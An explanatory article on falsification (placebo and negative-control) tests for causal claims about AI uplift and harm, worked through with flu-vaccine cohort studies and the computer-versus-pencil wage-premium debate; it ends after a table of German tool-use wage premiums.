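# Falsification tests for studies of AI uplift and harm

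## What a claim of AI uplift or harm compares, and how it can be tested

A falsification test checks a study of cause and effect by repeating its analysis where the supposed cause could not have had an effect. If an apparent effect shows up anyway, the original result is suspect. Epidemiologists call these tests negative controls, while economists and political scientists mostly call them placebo tests. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, searched seven leading political science journals and found no article mentioning a placebo test before 2009, but more than 50 in 2021.

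Falsification tests are relevant to many studies of artificial intelligence. Researchers have reported that AI speeds up office work, takes entry-level jobs, erodes doctors' skills and makes people lonelier. Each of these claims compares what happened with what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe the latter, so every study has to use a substitute for it, and collecting more data of the same kind will not fix a bad substitute.

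### Causal effects and counterfactuals

Most of this research uses the definition of a causal effect in Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*, which builds on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. For a person *u*, a treatment *t* and a control *c*, the causal effect is $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, the outcome the person would have with the treatment minus the outcome they would have with the control. A worker cannot spend the same month both with and without an AI assistant, so an observer sees at most one of the two outcomes. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual.

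Researchers can get around this problem statistically by estimating the treatment's average effect instead of its effect on each individual. They do this by comparing people who received the treatment with people who did not. Whether the comparison is valid depends on how people ended up in each group.

Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. A chatbot may help a student a lot compared with no help, but very little compared with a search engine. People in AI policy usually call this effect uplift. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe human uplift studies as measuring how much access to a language model changes people's performance relative to a counterfactual. They call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

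Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. A company has 100 support agents. Without AI, 50 strong agents resolve 12 tickets a day each, and 50 weaker ones resolve 8. An AI tool adds one ticket a day for anybody who uses it. The company lets people choose, and 40 of the strong agents take it up but only 10 of the weaker ones. Users now average 12.2 tickets a day and non-users 8.8. The difference is 3.4 tickets, but the tool's true effect is 1. The other 2.4 come from a gap in skill that existed before the tool arrived. Skill is a confounder here because it influences both who uses AI and how much they produce, so its effect can be mistaken for the tool's.

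This does happen, in a milder form. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Workers who used ChatGPT had earned slightly more than their colleagues before it existed. But they were also younger and less experienced, and each extra year of experience was associated with a 0.6 percentage point lower chance of having used ChatGPT for work. A study that ignored both ability and experience could therefore err in either direction.

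### Three study designs

Random assignment uses chance to decide who gets the AI. Given enough people, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of strong and weak workers, so the control group's average can stand in for the counterfactual. The design still assumes that the control group goes without AI, that the AI stays the same throughout the study, and that people do not drop out of one group more than the other. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, and heard about models that change during a trial and control participants who are hard to keep away from AI tools.

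Random assignment applies only to people who join a trial, so who joins can still bias the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that a growing number of programmers were declining to join its new trial because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this selection probably lowers the estimated speedup, presumably because the programmers who gain most from AI are the most likely to decline. The trial's records of time per task also became unreliable for programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

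Where nobody can randomise, a common choice is difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. A famous use of it, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts, is Card and Krueger's study of fast-food employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. The same subtraction works for an invented company that gives one of its two offices an AI assistant (figures are tickets per agent per day):

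| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the assistant | 10.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 |
| Office without it | 9.0 | 10.2 | +1.2 |

The estimated effect is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 tickets. Comparing the two offices only afterwards would have given 1.8, and comparing only the first office before and after would have given 2.0. The subtraction removes the first office's initial lead and the effect of anything that raised both offices' figures over the period, such as a simpler product.

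This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant, the first office would also have gained 1.2 tickets. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) states the general requirement that the control group's change capture every influence on the outcome over time except the treatment. If the first office would have gained 1.7 tickets anyway, the assistant's true effect is only 0.3. An event that falls in the same months and affects one office more, such as the arrival of a new manager, biases the estimate. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) adds the requirement of no anticipation, meaning that the coming treatment must not already have changed outcomes. Researchers often check whether the two groups were moving together before the treatment. How much reassurance this gives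 depends on the check's power, as the study of customer-support agents below illustrates.

Often a researcher has no lottery and no untreated office, and can only compare people who use AI with people who do not. The researcher can then adjust for recorded characteristics such as age, education and occupation. This assumes that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who uses AI is as good as random, which economists call unconfoundedness. In the example of the 100 agents, adjustment gives the correct effect if the company has recorded which agents are strong. Strong users resolve 13 tickets and strong non-users 12, while weaker users resolve 9 and weaker non-users 8, so the difference is 1 ticket in both groups. If the company has no record of skill, the analyst has only the unadjusted difference of 3.4 tickets.

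Comparisons without randomisation can give badly wrong answers, even after statistical adjustment. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews a 1986 study in which Robert LaLonde took a randomised trial of an American job-training programme, replaced its control group with people from national surveys, and tried to recover the trial's result by statistical adjustment. In the trial, training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. The adjusted estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative. Before the programme, the men in the trial had been earning about $3,000 a year, while the men in the surveys had been earning about $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey.

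### Falsification tests

An estimate alone, whether 3.4 tickets or 1, doesn't show whether the analysis behind it is faulty. A falsification test is meant to reveal a suspected fault by changing one part of the analysis so that AI can't have had an effect, and keeping everything else the same so that the fault can still appear. Epidemiologists use such tests to check for selection bias and misclassification as well as confounding, according to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026). The next section uses the flu vaccine case to explain when a test is informative.

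Eggers and colleagues classify the tests by what the researcher changes: the outcome, the treatment or the population. A false start date doesn't fit neatly into one category, since they note that a simple test of earlier trends can count as a changed outcome or a changed treatment. Here it has its own name, placebo date, because so much research on AI depends on the date of a launch.

A placebo outcome, or negative control outcome, is one that the AI could not have affected, such as what people earned before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard's finding is a test of this kind, and it is a reason not to credit AI with all of any later earnings gap between users and non-users. For the 100 support agents, the same test would show a gap of 2.4 tickets where there should be none.

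In a placebo-population test, researchers analyse people or firms that the treatment never reached as if it had reached them. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) estimated that news sites lost traffic after blocking the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. One of its checks assigned made-up blocking dates to publishers that had never blocked these programs. None of the estimates was statistically significant, but they were noisy and some were negative, so passing this check is only weak evidence for the paper's finding.

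Testing for an effect at a placebo date, when nothing relevant happened, can catch a bad design before anyone relies on it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether programmers at one company produced more when new AI models came out. A before-and-after comparison of all the programmers also showed effects in August 2025, when no model launched, because AI use was rising across the company. The main test therefore compared AI users with non-users in the same month. A placebo test may also fail because of a trend that runs opposite to the claimed effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that AI solves easily with problems it handles badly, and tried false break dates in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. College and high-school study time drifted slightly towards the AI-solvable problems before ChatGPT, so the earlier trend cannot explain the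 later fall in time spent on them.

A placebo treatment is a stand-in for AI use that cannot cause the outcome. In 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and co-workers reported in *Science* that researchers post more papers after they start using language models. They dated the start to the month when a detector first flagged one of the researcher's abstracts as AI-assisted. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argued in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this rule makes later months look productive by comparison, because the month before a first flag has no flags by construction, and months without flags tend to have few papers. As a placebo, they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". Output appeared to rise by 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.36 (roughly 43%) with their reconstruction of the real detector. When they moved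 the whole analysis to a false launch date of December 2020, output still appeared to rise by 0.11.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the artefact is real but disputed its size. The size depends on how often papers are flagged, and common words appear at a different rate from AI flags. When they flagged papers at random at the detector's rate, the detector's estimate was still 0.12 higher than the random one. They also classified researchers by their 2023 papers and compared their output in early 2024 with early 2022. Output had risen by about 17%, while the same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data gave roughly zero. They acknowledge that this comparison has no control group, and they claim only an association. The placebo treatment therefore discredited the original graph as evidence of an effect, but it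 did not establish that the effect is zero.

Falsification tests differ from robustness checks, in which a researcher re-estimates the same effect with other modelling choices to see whether the result stays similar. A biased estimate can be very robust. Imbens and Xu re-analysed LaLonde's data with modern methods, making sure that trainees and comparison men had similar enough recorded characteristics to compare. The methods largely agreed with one another, but placebo tests on earnings from before the training mostly failed.

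In a placebo test, the researcher reruns the analysis on data where the true effect is zero. The test has little in common with the inert pill in a drug trial except the name. Patients take that pill, and their responses are part of the trial's main comparison, whereas nobody receives anything in a placebo test.

### ChatGPT's launch as a natural experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months, according to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?* Researchers can compare outcomes before and after the launch, but ChatGPT reached everyone at once, so no state or office was left without access to serve as a control. Difference-in-differences also removes any change that users and non-users share. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* acknowledges this limit in its own test of model releases.

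Studies of jobs usually compare occupations by AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. The score does not show whether a given worker uses AI, and it is correlated with other influences on employment. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, found in *Looking for the Ladder* that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations were in information, finance and professional services, which they regard as the sectors most sensitive to borrowing costs. The share was under 2% in the least exposed fifth. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and had made 11 increases by July 2023 (Fortune, 2025). Job openings peaked in the month of the first increase. Some employers may also have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

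*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in data on US unemployment claims, exposed occupations seem to suffer a large effect after ChatGPT's launch if the analysis ignores interest rates, but no significant effect if it accounts for them. The paper calls the launch a "faulty natural experiment", partly because AI models were improving both before and after it, and employers hire according to what they expect AI to do as well as what it does today. Whether AI has nonetheless reduced young workers' employment is still disputed, and a later case covers that dispute.

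Because ChatGPT launched abruptly, it cannot have had any effect during the long period before its release. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used this period for a placebo test, comparing the year to September 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier. The choice of false launch date matters, because a date in a period of steady hiring would do little to expose a problem caused by a hiring slump. Iscenko and Curto Millet instead looked at early 2020, when employers cut hiring sharply for reasons that could not have included generative AI, and found that advertised vacancies fell further in AI-exposed occupations then too.

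## Flu vaccination and deaths before the flu season: how a negative control works

Flu vaccine research contains one of the clearest failures of a falsification test. Few randomised trials have measured how well the vaccine protects older people, so most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, which follow vaccinated and unvaccinated people through their medical records. Such studies in American health plans reported that vaccination cut deaths from all causes by 47%, according to *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* (Ridenhour, Campitelli and colleagues, 2013).

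That is hard to believe, because flu causes only a small share of deaths even in winter. Ridenhour and colleagues describe another study, which estimated that vaccination prevented 4.6% of all deaths during flu seasons and 47% of the deaths associated with flu. Those figures imply that flu was involved in about one death in ten, so even a perfect vaccine could cut total deaths by only about 10%.

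Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, repeated the comparison at times of year when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, to find the source of the problem. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means no difference.

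| | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

During the flu season, vaccinated people had a 44% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people, similar to what earlier studies had found. But before the season, their risk was 61% lower. The vaccine cannot have caused that difference, so the people who got vaccinated must have been healthier to begin with. Epidemiologists call this healthy vaccinee bias.

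The gap also shrinks over the year, probably because the frailest unvaccinated people die first and leave a healthier group behind. If the vaccine had prevented a large share of deaths, the relative risk should have fallen during the season, but it rises from one period to the next. A bias this large would hide a true reduction of 5%, so the pattern doesn't show that the vaccine is useless.

Jackson and colleagues also made the usual adjustment for the illnesses in people's medical records, and the vaccine looked even better in all three periods. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, explain how that can happen. People with chronic diseases are more likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look worse than it is, while healthy vaccinee bias makes it look better. Diagnosis codes capture chronic disease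 fairly well but frailty poorly, so adjusting for them mostly removes the first bias and leaves the second. In their review of 23 studies, adjustment raised the vaccine's apparent effect on deaths by 12% on average. Nine of the studies still showed significant "protection" outside the flu season after adjustment.

### The two conditions for a negative control

Bots and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology. The three took the idea from laboratory science, where an experimenter repeats a procedure without its key ingredient. If the result still appears, something other than that ingredient must be causing it.

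The treatment must not cause the negative control outcome, and that outcome must share the sources of bias that threaten the main comparison. Deaths before the flu season meet both conditions reasonably well. A flu vaccine can prevent almost no deaths when no flu is circulating, while frailty makes people less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to die in any month. If the treatment does affect the control outcome, an association between them may be a real effect rather than a sign of bias. Finding no association is informative about the main result only if the control outcome shares its sources of bias.

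A negative control outcome can also be a different illness. Ridenhour and colleagues used hospital admissions for urinary tract infections, which a flu vaccine should not prevent.

The same two conditions apply, with the roles swapped, when a researcher replaces the treatment. *Association of Influenza Vaccination With SARS-CoV-2 Infection and Associated Hospitalization and Mortality* found that older people who got a flu vaccine had a 27% to 42% lower risk of dying from COVID-19. But people who had gone for a health examination in 2018 or 2019 also had an 18% lower risk. An examination before the pandemic can hardly have protected anyone against the virus, so at least part of the flu vaccine's apparent benefit probably arose because people who look after their health are more likely to get vaccinated.

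Eggers and colleagues illustrate a placebo population with a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. Places with better reception of Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties in 2014, but they might have done so without it. Peisakhin and Rozenas repeated the analysis among Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the local signal, and found no relationship between signal quality and support for Russia. Eggers and colleagues doubt that the two populations are similar enough for this test to be decisive. Satellite owners may be richer and move house more often, so the original bias could be weaker among them and the test could miss it.

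### Effect, bias and sampling error

Eggers and colleagues put the argument into a general form. Any estimate is the sum of three parts:

$$\hat\delta = \delta + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the estimate, $\delta$ the true average effect, $b$ the bias and $\varepsilon$ the sampling error, which is the part due to chance. The placebo analysis has the same three parts:

$$\hat\delta_p = \delta_p + b_p + \varepsilon_p$$

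The researcher sees only the two totals on the left. To learn about $b$ from $\hat\delta_p$, they need two main assumptions. The no-effect assumption is that $\delta_p = 0$. The linked-bias assumption is that the two biases come and go together: if $b$ is zero then so is $b_p$, and if $b$ is not zero then neither is $b_p$. (Eggers and colleagues treat these two halves as separate assumptions, because the first keeps false alarms rare and the second gives the test its power.)

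Relative risks multiply, so the flu figures must be converted to logarithms to fit this equation. The estimate for deaths during the season is $\ln 0.56 = -0.58$, and the placebo estimate from before the season is $\ln 0.39 = -0.94$. With $\delta_p = 0$, the −0.94 must be bias plus sampling error. Its confidence interval runs from −1.11 to −0.76, so sampling error cannot explain much of the estimate. The bias before the season was larger than the estimate during the season. Jackson and colleagues concluded that bias could explain all the apparent benefit.

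The linked-bias assumption requires that a problem in one analysis would also appear in the other, which is why a placebo test changes only one part of the original analysis. The assumption does not restrict the relative sizes of $b$ and $b_p$.

Some tests instead check for a fault in $\varepsilon$, where the study understates how far chance alone could move its estimate. Eggers and colleagues recount a dispute over whether shark attacks in New Jersey cost Woodrow Wilson votes in 1916. Achen and Bartels found that the state's beach counties had turned against him more than its other counties, and calculated that chance would produce such a gap about 1% of the time. Fowler and Hall made the same comparison for 593 combinations of state and election year without any shark attacks. They found a "significant" gap in 27% of them, while a sound method would find one in about 5%. Votes in coastal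 and inland counties often change differently for reasons unrelated to shark attacks.

### How much a pass or a failure should change the odds

No single test is conclusive. A sound design sometimes fails by chance, and a flawed one sometimes passes. Eggers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what a result is worth. Let $H_0$ be the hypothesis that the design is sound and $H_1$ the hypothesis that it has some particular flaw. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a sound design fails the test, and $p_1$ the chance that the flawed design fails it, which is the test's power. If $x$ out of $n$ independent tests fail, then

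$$\frac{\Pr(H_0 \mid x)}{\Pr(H_1 \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(H_0)}{\Pr(H_1)} \times \frac{p_0^{\,x}(1-p_0)^{n-x}}{p_1^{\,x}(1-p_1)^{n-x}}$$

For a single test, a pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by $(1-p_0)/(1-p_1)$, and a failure multiplies them by $p_0/p_1$. Suppose the false-alarm rate $p_0$ is the conventional 5% and the power $p_1$ is 30%. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, while a failure divides them by 6. The last two columns of the table show how the results change the belief of someone who starts out thinking the design is equally likely to be sound or flawed.

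| Power | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by | Chance the design is sound after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 6 | 58% | 14% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 16 | 83% | 6% |

So passing a weak test should hardly change anyone's mind, though failing one is still quite informative. If the test's power is no higher than its false-alarm rate, neither result is informative.

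Passing five tests with 30% power each multiplies the odds that the design is sound by about 4.6, nearly as much as passing one test with 80% power. But this holds only if the tests are independent. Five tests that would all miss the same flaw provide little more evidence than one. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. A sound design will fail at least one of five independent tests about 23% of the time.

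How to interpret a failed test also depends on how likely bias was beforehand. If a study assigned treatment at random, a single failed test is more likely to be due to chance than to faulty randomization.

Eggers and colleagues offer the formula more as a guide to reasoning than as something to calculate, because researchers seldom know $p_1$. The formula also sorts every result into pass or fail, which ignores how far the result was from the borderline. Jackson and colleagues' result for deaths before the season was far from it, so it is much stronger evidence against the original studies than a typical failure would be.

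### How a test can mislead

The simplest way to get a false pass is to choose a control that lacks the bias in the main analysis. Suppose Jackson and colleagues had looked only at hospital admissions for pneumonia or flu, and only after the season. The relative risk was 0.95 and its confidence interval included 1, so the test would have passed by the usual standard. A reader might then have accepted the 18% reduction in admissions during the season as an effect of the vaccine. But admissions were already 28% lower before the season. Most of the bias had faded by spring, so the spring test had little chance of detecting it.

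A control can also show no effect because two biases cancel. Chronic disease and frailty bias estimates of the flu vaccine's effect in opposite directions. If these biases were equally strong for some control outcome, it would pass, even though they might not cancel for the main outcome. A small bias in the control can also accompany a large one in the main estimate (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023, *Negative controls*), so even a precise control result close to zero does not guarantee that the main estimate is unbiased.

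A negative control can give a false alarm when it has a bias of its own. Suppose a researcher counts deaths in September, before anyone can get the vaccine, and groups people by whether they got it in October. Everyone who died in September will be in the unvaccinated group, so the vaccine will seem to have prevented deaths before it was available. A study that starts counting deaths only after people are vaccinated doesn't have this bias.

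This problem affects hospital admissions less, since most people admitted in September are still alive to get vaccinated in October. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study in Manitoba, Canada, found implausible differences between the two groups even before vaccine distribution began. It also found that, before flu was circulating, people who went unvaccinated that season had higher rates of both admission and death. As in Seattle, standard adjustment made the bias worse.

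The last possibility is that the treatment does affect the control. The vaccine may affect deaths after the flu season, because someone who catches flu in February may die of its complications in April. Part of the 0.74 in Jackson and colleagues' table could then be a real benefit of the vaccine. Eggers and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a study of whether the availability of American assault weapons increased murders in Mexico. The study used suicides and accidents as placebo outcomes, but guns could plausibly affect those too. Such an effect usually causes a false alarm, though it can also hide a bias in the opposite direction.

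Outcomes from before the treatment avoid this last problem, as long as people did not change their behaviour in anticipation. For later outcomes and placebo treatments, researchers have to argue that no effect is possible. A placebo treatment may also appear to work because people who get it also tend to get the real one. For example, people who go for health examinations are probably more likely to get vaccinated, so a test that uses examinations as the placebo treatment should normally adjust for vaccination.

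No statistical test can confirm that a control shares the main analysis's bias, so readers depend on the researcher's reasons for thinking it does, which papers rarely include. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, mostly in research on the effects of medicines. Only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to address.

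### Why a non-significant placebo result proves little

Researchers commonly conclude that their design has passed the test because the main estimate is statistically significant and the placebo estimate is not. This conclusion can be wrong even if the control is good. Suppose an AI tool appears to add 2.2 tickets a day to a support agent's output, and the placebo estimate is 1.5, each with a standard error of 1.0. The first estimate is significant at the 5% level and the second isn't. But the difference between them is only 0.7, and if the two are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}$, or about 1.4. The data are therefore compatible with the same bias producing both estimates.

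In the blog post *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman criticises the default in econometrics of completely ignoring a placebo estimate that is not significant. An estimate of 1.5 then has the same influence on the conclusion as an estimate of zero.

Few comparisons outside an experiment are completely free of bias, so in a very large study almost any negative control will show a statistically significant association, even if the bias is too small to matter.

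Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, propose reversing the burden of proof. In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes that the design is valid until the data show otherwise, so a small and noisy study passes easily. In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the design is invalid and needs enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. The researcher chooses an equivalence range, within which any difference is too small to matter, and the study passes only if the data rule out differences outside that range.

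For the AI tool, a researcher might decide that a bias of up to half a ticket a day is tolerable. A placebo estimate of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2 has a 90% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which lies within that range, so the estimate passes. (A test at the 5% level conventionally uses a 90% interval.) With a standard error of 1.0, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 1.7, so the estimate fails, although it would have passed an ordinary test. The estimate for hospital admissions after the flu season would also fail any reasonably strict version of the test, because its interval of 0.85 to 1.07 allows for a bias of 15%, nearly as large as the 18% reduction being checked.

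The difficult part is choosing the range. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that whether a bias in the control counts as small depends on how it relates to the bias in the main estimate, and researchers usually do not know that relationship. Eggers and colleagues consider equivalence tests a reasonable answer to the misreading of weak tests, but an imprecise test is uninformative whether it is an equivalence test or a standard one. They also warn that researchers who need a significant result to pass may adjust the analysis until they get one. Choosing the range before seeing the data would help prevent this.

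### Using negative controls to correct bias

Subtracting a placebo estimate from the main estimate removes the bias only if both estimates are biased by the same amount. A falsification test only needs the two biases to occur together. Difference-in-differences is an example of subtraction, with the gap between the two groups before the treatment as the placebo estimate. Rohde and Hazlett (2023), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, call the assumption of equal biases equiconfounding and show that it is the same assumption as parallel trends.

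The corrected flu estimate depends heavily on which period is used to measure the bias. Dividing the relative risk of death during the flu season by the relative risk before it (equivalent to subtracting their logarithms) gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean vaccination raised deaths by 44%. Dividing by the relative risk after the season instead gives 0.56/0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction. Neither estimate is credible, because the bias was changing throughout the year.

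Rohde and Hazlett's alternative is to make the assumption adjustable:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{main estimate} - m \times (\text{placebo estimate} - \text{true placebo effect})$$

Here $m$ is the ratio of the bias in the main estimate to the bias in the placebo estimate. If $m = 1$ and the true placebo effect is zero, the correction is to subtract the placebo estimate from the main estimate. Since nobody knows $m$, the researcher tries a range of plausible values and reports the resulting estimates. Rohde and Hazlett applied this to data from the job-training programme that LaLonde studied, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, their range of estimates included the randomised trial's result.

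The method does not always give a useful answer. If we apply the same arithmetic to the logarithms of the flu figures, with deaths before the season as the control, an $m$ of 0.56 implies that vaccination cut deaths by 5%, while an $m$ of 0.62 implies that it had no effect. Nobody could know $m$ that precisely, so this control can discredit the 44% estimate but cannot provide a better one.

Subtraction also adds noise. Gelman notes that it doubles the variance of the estimate, which is a serious drawback if the placebo estimate was mostly noise. He recommends subtracting only part of it. With several repetitions of the study, a statistical model can estimate how large that part should be. With only one study, the researcher has to rely on prior knowledge, and Gelman says he has no good examples of how to do that. A commenter on his post made the more basic objection that the corrected estimate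 rests on a new assumption, which then needs its own falsification test.

Some methods avoid assuming that the biases are equal. Penning de Vries and Groenwold review one called the control outcome calibration approach. It assumes that the outcome a person would have had without the treatment captures everything that links the treatment to the control. If the treatment adds the same amount $\theta$ for everyone, that outcome is $Y - \theta A$, where $Y$ is the observed outcome and $A$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for others. In the simplest version, the control $Z$ then follows

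$$Z = \beta_0 + \beta_2 (Y - \theta A)$$

apart from random error. A regression of $Z$ on $A$ and $Y$ gives a coefficient of $\beta_1 = -\beta_2\theta$ on $A$, so the effect is $\theta = -\beta_1/\beta_2$.

In the earlier example of the 100 support agents, let $Z$ be the number of tickets each agent resolved per day before the tool arrived. For both strong and weak agents, $Z$ equals $Y$ minus 1 for users and $Y$ for non-users. The regression therefore gives $\beta_1 = -1$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, and the method recovers the true effect of one ticket per day even though the company has no record of which agents are strong.

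Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that this approach becomes biased if the tool helps some people more than others, if the untreated outcome does not capture all of the shared confounding, or if the outcome is measured with random error. Such random error would not bias an ordinary regression. Another approach uses a control treatment and a control outcome together. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* applies it to vaccines. Neither control affects the other, so an association between them gives information about the hidden confounder. This approach requires two valid controls instead of one, and further assumptions about how the confounder affects each.

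A researcher with dozens of negative controls can use them to measure how often a method goes wrong. Bots and colleagues describe how Schuemie and co-workers ran the same analysis on 37 drugs in one case and 67 in another, none of which should have caused the side effect in question. The spread of the resulting estimates shows what the method tends to produce when the true effect is zero, and the researcher judges the main estimate against that spread. This adjustment makes real effects easier to miss, and it helps little if the controls do not have the same biases as the main comparison.

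The more convincing corrections came from better data and a different comparison. Michael Jackson and co-workers searched individual medical records for signs of frailty and serious illness that diagnosis codes leave out. MDedge reported that vaccinated people had appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season, but that this difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for frailty. With the same adjustments, they estimated that vaccination reduced pneumonia by 8% during the flu season, with a confidence interval from −10% to 23%, according to Ridenhour and colleagues. A simulation had predicted a 7% reduction for a vaccine that prevents 55% of flu infections. However, a control loses most of its value as an independent check once researchers have used it to choose their adjustments.

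Ridenhour and colleagues instead compared each group with itself over time, using 15 years of data on people aged 65 and over in Ontario. If deaths rise by 10% among unvaccinated people in weeks when flu is circulating, and by 8% among vaccinated people, the vaccine has prevented a fifth of flu-associated deaths. This holds even if one group was healthier all along, provided that flu would have raised deaths by the same proportion in both groups without the vaccine. For weeks with moderate flu activity, they estimated that vaccination prevented 22% of flu-associated deaths (confidence interval −6% to 42%). That came to about 1.6% of all deaths, compared with the 47% in the earlier cohort studies.

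## Computers, pencils and wages: a placebo treatment and the reply to it

Jackson and colleagues tested the flu vaccine by counting deaths at a time of year when it could have no effect. The best-known falsification test of a claim about technology kept wages as the outcome but replaced computer use with pencil use as the treatment.

The pay gap between American college and high-school graduates widened during the 1980s, and some economists suspected that computers were responsible. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1993) estimated that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15% more than similar people who did not. On that estimate, the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the financial return to education.

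### Krueger's estimate and his own checks

In the 1991 working-paper version, Krueger used American survey data on about 13,000 workers in October 1984 and as many in October 1989. His regression was

$$\ln W_i = X_i\beta + \alpha C_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $W_i$ is a worker's hourly wage, $X_i$ stands for recorded characteristics such as education and experience, and $C_i$ is 1 if the worker uses a computer on the job and 0 otherwise. The term $\varepsilon_i$ contains everything else that affects pay. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the computer premium, and it measures the effect of using a computer only if computer use is unrelated to $\varepsilon_i$.

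In 1989 computer users earned 38% more than non-users before any adjustment. Adjusting for education, experience and other personal characteristics cut the gap to 21%. Adding detailed occupations cut it to 14%, and adding industries as well cut it to 11%. Krueger recognised that since the gap kept shrinking as controls were added, it might shrink further with controls the survey lacked. But he also doubted that occupation should be a control, since computer skills may get people into better-paid occupations.

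Krueger tested in several ways whether using a computer actually raised wages. In one test, which was close to a placebo treatment, he looked at people who used a computer only at home. He reasoned that if computer use were just a sign of ability, they should earn as much extra as people who used one only at work. In 1989 the premium was about 18% for work use and 7% for home use, and he took the difference as support for a causal reading. However, a home computer should not raise someone's wage at all, and 7% is far too large to be due to chance. Krueger pointed out that some of these people may have been doing office work at home, but if that does not explain the 7%, the premium is a sign of bias.

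He also argued that if employers had given computers to their best workers first, the premium should have fallen as computers spread. The share of workers using a computer rose from 25% to 37% in five years, but the premium went up slightly. However, the rewards for skill were rising generally in those years, which could have hidden such a fall.

Of the tasks people used computers for, email carried the highest wage premium. Krueger's explanation was that senior executives use a lot of email, which would make that premium a result of selection. For computer use as a whole, he tentatively concluded that the premium might be causal.

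### The same regression with pencils

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, used three German surveys that asked workers about many different tools. The wage premium for using a computer was very similar in Germany and the United States. But they also found large premiums for using a calculator, a telephone, or a pen or pencil, and for sitting down at work.

The table gives their estimates for 1979 to 1991/92 and those that *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) added for 1998/99. In every row except the first, the regression includes all the tools together, so the pencil figure compares pencil users with non-users who use the same other tools and have the same recorded characteristics. The figures are differences in log wages (0.126 is about 13%), with standard errors between 0.006 and 0.011.

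| | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1998/99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, without the other tools | 0.112 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.204 |
| Computer | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| Calculator | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Telephone | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.045 | −0.019 |
| Pen or pencil | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
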